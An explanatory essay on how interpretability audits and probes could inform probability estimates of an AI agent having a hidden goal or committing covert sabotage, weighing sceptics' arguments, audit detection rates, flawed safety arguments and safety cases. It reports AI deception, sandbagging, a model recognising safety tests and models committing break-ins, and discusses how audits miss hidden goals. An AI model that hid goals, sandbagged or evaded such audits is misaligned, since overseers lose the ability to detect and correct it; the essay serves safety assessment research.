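This conclusion conflicts with a common hope for interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes uses because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour, and that better interpretability could help.

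### Why sceptics expect little

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, no longer thinks interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and tentatively sets the standard at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to meet that standard without a breakthrough. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to check them against. He thinks researchers might catch a model deceiving people, but doubts they could show that a model has no mechanism for deception. In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to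 new generations of models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can explain a large model in terms of its parts. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to omit nearly everything. They argue that it will omit the edge cases, where risks often arise. They also cite disappointing results, such as those from a popular method that highlights the parts of an image a classifier supposedly relied on. The highlighted parts barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values.

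Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, criticizes the plan of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns doesn't make a model dangerous, and an ability such as hacking can come from many features that look harmless separately. He also quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who argues that a model that has never had a chance to seize power may contain no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. There may then be nothing to find, even though the model might still take the chance if it came. Segerie called auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach", though he has since said that this is now a little too strong.

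### Rare harms and unexplained parts

Some harms are common enough to count. Anthropic searched transcripts and found break-ins by its models, and a developer can test how often a model helps with a cyberattack. The sceptical argument applies better to covert sabotage, but even there only the rate per task is tiny. The developer's estimated 2% chance that the model has a hidden goal is not small, though it is hard to check against real cases.

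The unexplained part of a model could contain a harmful mechanism, but that possibility alone doesn't make one likely. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the tidier part of a model, which researchers have a better chance of understanding, though he says he can't be sure. Some theoretical results suggest that a model could hide deception so well that no feasible search would find it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that these results cover any model possible in principle, whereas real models come from training, which may not produce such well-hidden mechanisms. Neither argument gives a figure for how much of the danger lies in the unexplained part.

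One commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the question by running only that part, which would remove any deceptive circuit in the other 0.1%. Other commenters replied that existing explanations cover about 20% to 50% of the small parts they describe, and that a readable feature can carry information its label doesn't mention.

### How much depends on the prior?

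The sceptics are right that no track record supports the developer's 2%. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the 1975 reactor study, trusted racetrack odds because the people setting them had seen so many races, but nobody has seen many models with hidden goals that arose naturally.

However, a decision can depend on the evidence even if the prior is a guess. The audit catches 80% of hidden goals and falsely flags 10% of clean models, so a clean result divides the odds of a hidden goal by 4.5 and an alarm multiplies them by 8. If the highest acceptable probability of a hidden goal is 1%, anyone whose prior is between 0.13% and 4.3% should release the agent after a clean result and hold it back after an alarm. Two assessors whose priors differ thirtyfold could therefore make the same decision. An assessor whose prior is 20% would hold the agent back after either result, so in that case the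 prior does determine the decision.

The table shows how this range of priors depends on the audit's detection rate, again with a 10% false-alarm rate and a 1% limit.

| Detection rate | Priors for which the audit decides |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.10% to 27% |
| 80% | 0.13% to 4.3% |
| 44% | 0.23% to 1.6% |
| 30% | 0.34% to 1.3% |
| 10% | None |

The sceptical argument is therefore stronger against the detection rate. Researchers can measure how often an audit catches planted goals, but if it caught goals that arose naturally only 10% of the time, its result would be of no use to anyone.

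### Harms that nobody has listed

A more radical objection is that a probability may not be meaningful. Economists distinguish risk, where we know how likely each outcome is, from cases where we know only what could happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that advanced AI is worse than either, because analysts can't list what could happen. Standard probability theory starts from a defined set of outcomes, so without one, they write, probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning". They acknowledge in a footnote that some theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, don't accept the standard formulation.

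This objection is weaker when the developer defines the harm by its result. Either the agent commits severe covert sabotage during the year or it doesn't, and those two outcomes cover every case even if nobody can list the methods it might use. A life insurer doesn't need a list of every way to die either, but it does have records of deaths, and the developer still has no comparable records of sabotage. The objection is stronger against an estimate of a model's total risk, because that total includes harms nobody has thought of, which we can't define by their results.

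Carpenter and colleagues also want numerical estimates. They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that another, with experience in insurance, estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating this would gradually leave fewer catastrophes unimagined. Their model is a US terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimated their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, in a scenario that specified the street corner and the wind. The insurers did not have to estimate the probability of the attack, so the exercise is a precedent only for the easier half of the proposal. Interpretability might help with the stories, since Nanda expects it to be good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's strange behaviour.

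### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a carefully calculated probability assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

A safety report gives only $P(X\mid A)$. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is

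$$0.99\times10^{-9}+0.01\times0.001\approx10^{-5},$$

or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. Improving the report's estimate to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

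Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. Two researchers did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. The corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

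*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment was wrong. It treats this chance as the main part of an upper bound on the risk of disaster. The risk would be that high only if disaster were certain when the assessment was wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide errors into three kinds, any of which could affect an estimate based on interpretability. The theory could be wrong, for example if features are not the units a network computes with. The model of the system could be wrong, as when a circuit matches a network on sampled prompts but not on others. Or the calculation could be wrong, as it was in the code that overstated a deception probe's performance until Cooney and colleagues corrected it.

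How much this matters depends on the risk limit. A 1% chance of a flawed argument adds at most one percentage point to any estimate, and only a tenth of a point if sabotage has a 10% chance in that case. The developer, whose limit is 1% a year, could allow for that. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a much stricter limit, under which a developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million. If a flawed argument left a 1 in 1,000 risk, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10,000, and nothing in interpretability is close to that reliable.

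A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. The Large Hadron Collider's assessors argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. They added that any that didn't evaporate should keep their electric charge, so similar ones produced by cosmic rays would have been noticeable. They also argued that the survival of dense stars ruled out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. Interpretability could provide this kind of backup, even if nobody would rely on it alone. If an argument from behavioural tests has a 10% chance of being flawed, and an interpretability argument would also fail in a fifth of the cases where the first is flawed, the chance that both fail is 2%.

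### What a release decision implies

The developer has to decide whether to deploy even if it distrusts every number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares decisions about AI with the decision to launch the Shuttle *Challenger*, when engineers also had no large trials to draw on. It argues that people managing risks often have to use rough, disputed probabilities based on expert judgment. They have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options, because they can't avoid choosing.

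Suppose releasing the agent is worth $10 million and severe sabotage would cost $1 billion, counting everyone's losses. Release is worthwhile only if the chance of sabotage is below 1%. A developer deciding whether to release the agent is therefore implicitly judging whether the chance is below 1%, even if nobody writes down a number.

This reply is correct, but the decision implies only that the developer puts the probability above or below 1%. It doesn't justify a figure like 0.45% or give any reason to think the developer chose the right side.

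Nanda objects to people who notice every weakness of behavioural testing but assume that interpretability has no equally serious ones. The same objection applies in reverse. A set of 10,000 clean tests can miss a hidden trigger as easily as a probe can, so a sceptic who rejects probabilities based on partial understanding should also reject those based on partial testing. That would be a reason to withhold the agent rather than to release it without interpretability evidence.

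### When evidence is worth paying for

Evidence is useful if it could change the decision. At a 2% chance of sabotage, the expected loss from releasing the agent is $20 million, twice the benefit, so without an audit the developer should not release it.

With an 80% detection rate, the audit would clear 8,860 out of 10,000 such agents, including 40 with hidden goals. Releasing the cleared agents would bring in $88.6 billion and cost $40 billion, an average gain of about $4.9 million per agent audited. The developer should be willing to pay up to that much for each audit. If the detection rate were only 30%, releasing the cleared agents would lose money on average. The developer would then refuse to release an agent whatever its audit result, so the audit would be worth nothing.

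If the developer considers rates of 80% and 30% equally likely, a clean result leaves the chance of a hidden goal just above 1%, and the audit is again worth nothing by itself. If an experiment could show which rate is correct, there would be a 50% chance of finding that it is 80%, which would make the audit worth $4.9 million. The audit and the experiment together are therefore worth about $2.4 million. Here, learning more about the audit is more useful than repeating it on the same agent.

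### Ranges instead of single figures

The developer could also work with a range of probabilities, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. The audit that caught 8 of 10 planted goals left a 0.06% to 1.2% chance of a hidden goal after a clean result. If the developer's limit were 1.5%, the whole range would be acceptable and it could release the agent without settling on a figure. But its actual limit is 1%, which is inside the range, so the range leaves the decision open.

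That range accounts only for the uncertainty from the small number of planted goals. It assumes that the prior is exactly 2% and that natural goals are as easy to find as planted ones. If the prior could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, the range widens to between 0.03% and 3.2%, and the developer can no longer tell whether the risk is below even a 1.5% limit. If the developer knew nothing about the unexplained part, the range should run from 0% to 100%. Reporting a range therefore avoids false precision, but the developer still needs evidence about natural flaws.

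When the risk limit falls inside the estimated range, the developer needs a decision rule. A cautious rule uses the top of the range, so the developer doesn't release the agent until better evidence brings the top below the limit. The developer could also release the agent for fewer tasks or with fewer permissions, so that even the top of the range is tolerable. Choosing a rule means judging who should bear the uncertainty, which can't be determined from interpretability evidence.

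### Decisions that need less than an absolute figure

A developer can make some useful decisions without knowing how likely sabotage is. For example, it may have to choose between two agents that seem equally likely to have a hidden goal. If the audit clears one and flags the other, the odds of a hidden goal are 36 times higher for the flagged agent, whatever the prior. With a 30% detection rate, they are still almost four times higher. The ranking is correct as long as the audit flags flawed models more often than clean ones. This condition failed in the sandbagging game, where the auditors suspected every benign model and missed one of the two sandbaggers. It can also fail if one of the agents is better at hiding.

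Interpretability can also expose weak tests without estimating the model's risk, as NLA did when it detected that Opus 4.6 recognized a safety test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) discusses Anthropic's work on test recognition in a Claude Sonnet model, where simply steering the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. His team has shifted from trying to understand whole models to work it can check on current models, using tasks that stand in for specific safety goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work.

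This also partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott, who recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits. Many probes already use such patterns. Once researchers have measured a probe's error rates, its results can change a probability even if nobody can explain why the probe works.

An alarm can justify stopping a release without an exact risk estimate. Suppose a more confident developer starts with a 0.5% chance of a hidden goal and would normally release the agent. An alarm raises the chance to 3.9% if the audit detects 80% of hidden goals, and to 1.5% if it detects only 30%. Both figures exceed the 1% limit, so the developer should stop even if it doesn't know which detection rate is right. At the 80% rate, this conclusion holds unless the audit falsely flags more than about 40% of clean models. Nanda is also more hopeful about using interpretability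 to show that a model is misaligned than to rule misalignment out.

### False precision and vague words

A number can give people more confidence than its evidence supports. The summary of the 1975 reactor study did this, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement. But Lewis and colleagues could identify an arbitrary guess about control rods because the study included the calculation.

Verbal arguments can also create false confidence. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and Buhl and colleagues note that critics accuse them of giving false assurance. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way. Avoiding numbers also makes decisions harder. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues explain that researchers have developed detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, but without probabilities it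 is hard to use them to decide which safeguard to fund first or where to set a limit.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. With 90% confidence in each, multiplying gives only 48%. If Nanda is right, probes are unlikely to reach 99.3% on new models, so a probe result shouldn't be a necessary step in an argument. A probe could still provide a second reason to believe a step. If two independent reasons each have a 92% chance of being sound, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is.

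Barrett and colleagues also separate the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A forecaster might predict a sunny day and add that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. The distinction matters when a developer decides how strong a claim to make. If the developer is 90% confident in an argument that its agent will never commit sabotage, the overall chance of sabotage could still be as high as 10%, because sabotage could be certain if the argument is wrong. If it is instead 99.7% confident in an argument that the chance is at most 0.5%, the overall chance is at most 0.8%. The developer can therefore justify the release with the weaker claim but not with the stronger one.

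They found it difficult to justify their numbers but concluded that trying to do so can improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. They recommend having people outside the company look for flaws in the argument and showing executives confidence levels visually rather than in text.

For the audit, the developer could report a 0.06% to 1.2% chance of a hidden goal, assuming the prior is 2% and natural goals are as easy to find as planted ones. A reader who rejects either assumption can recalculate the range, but could not do so from a rating of "very low".
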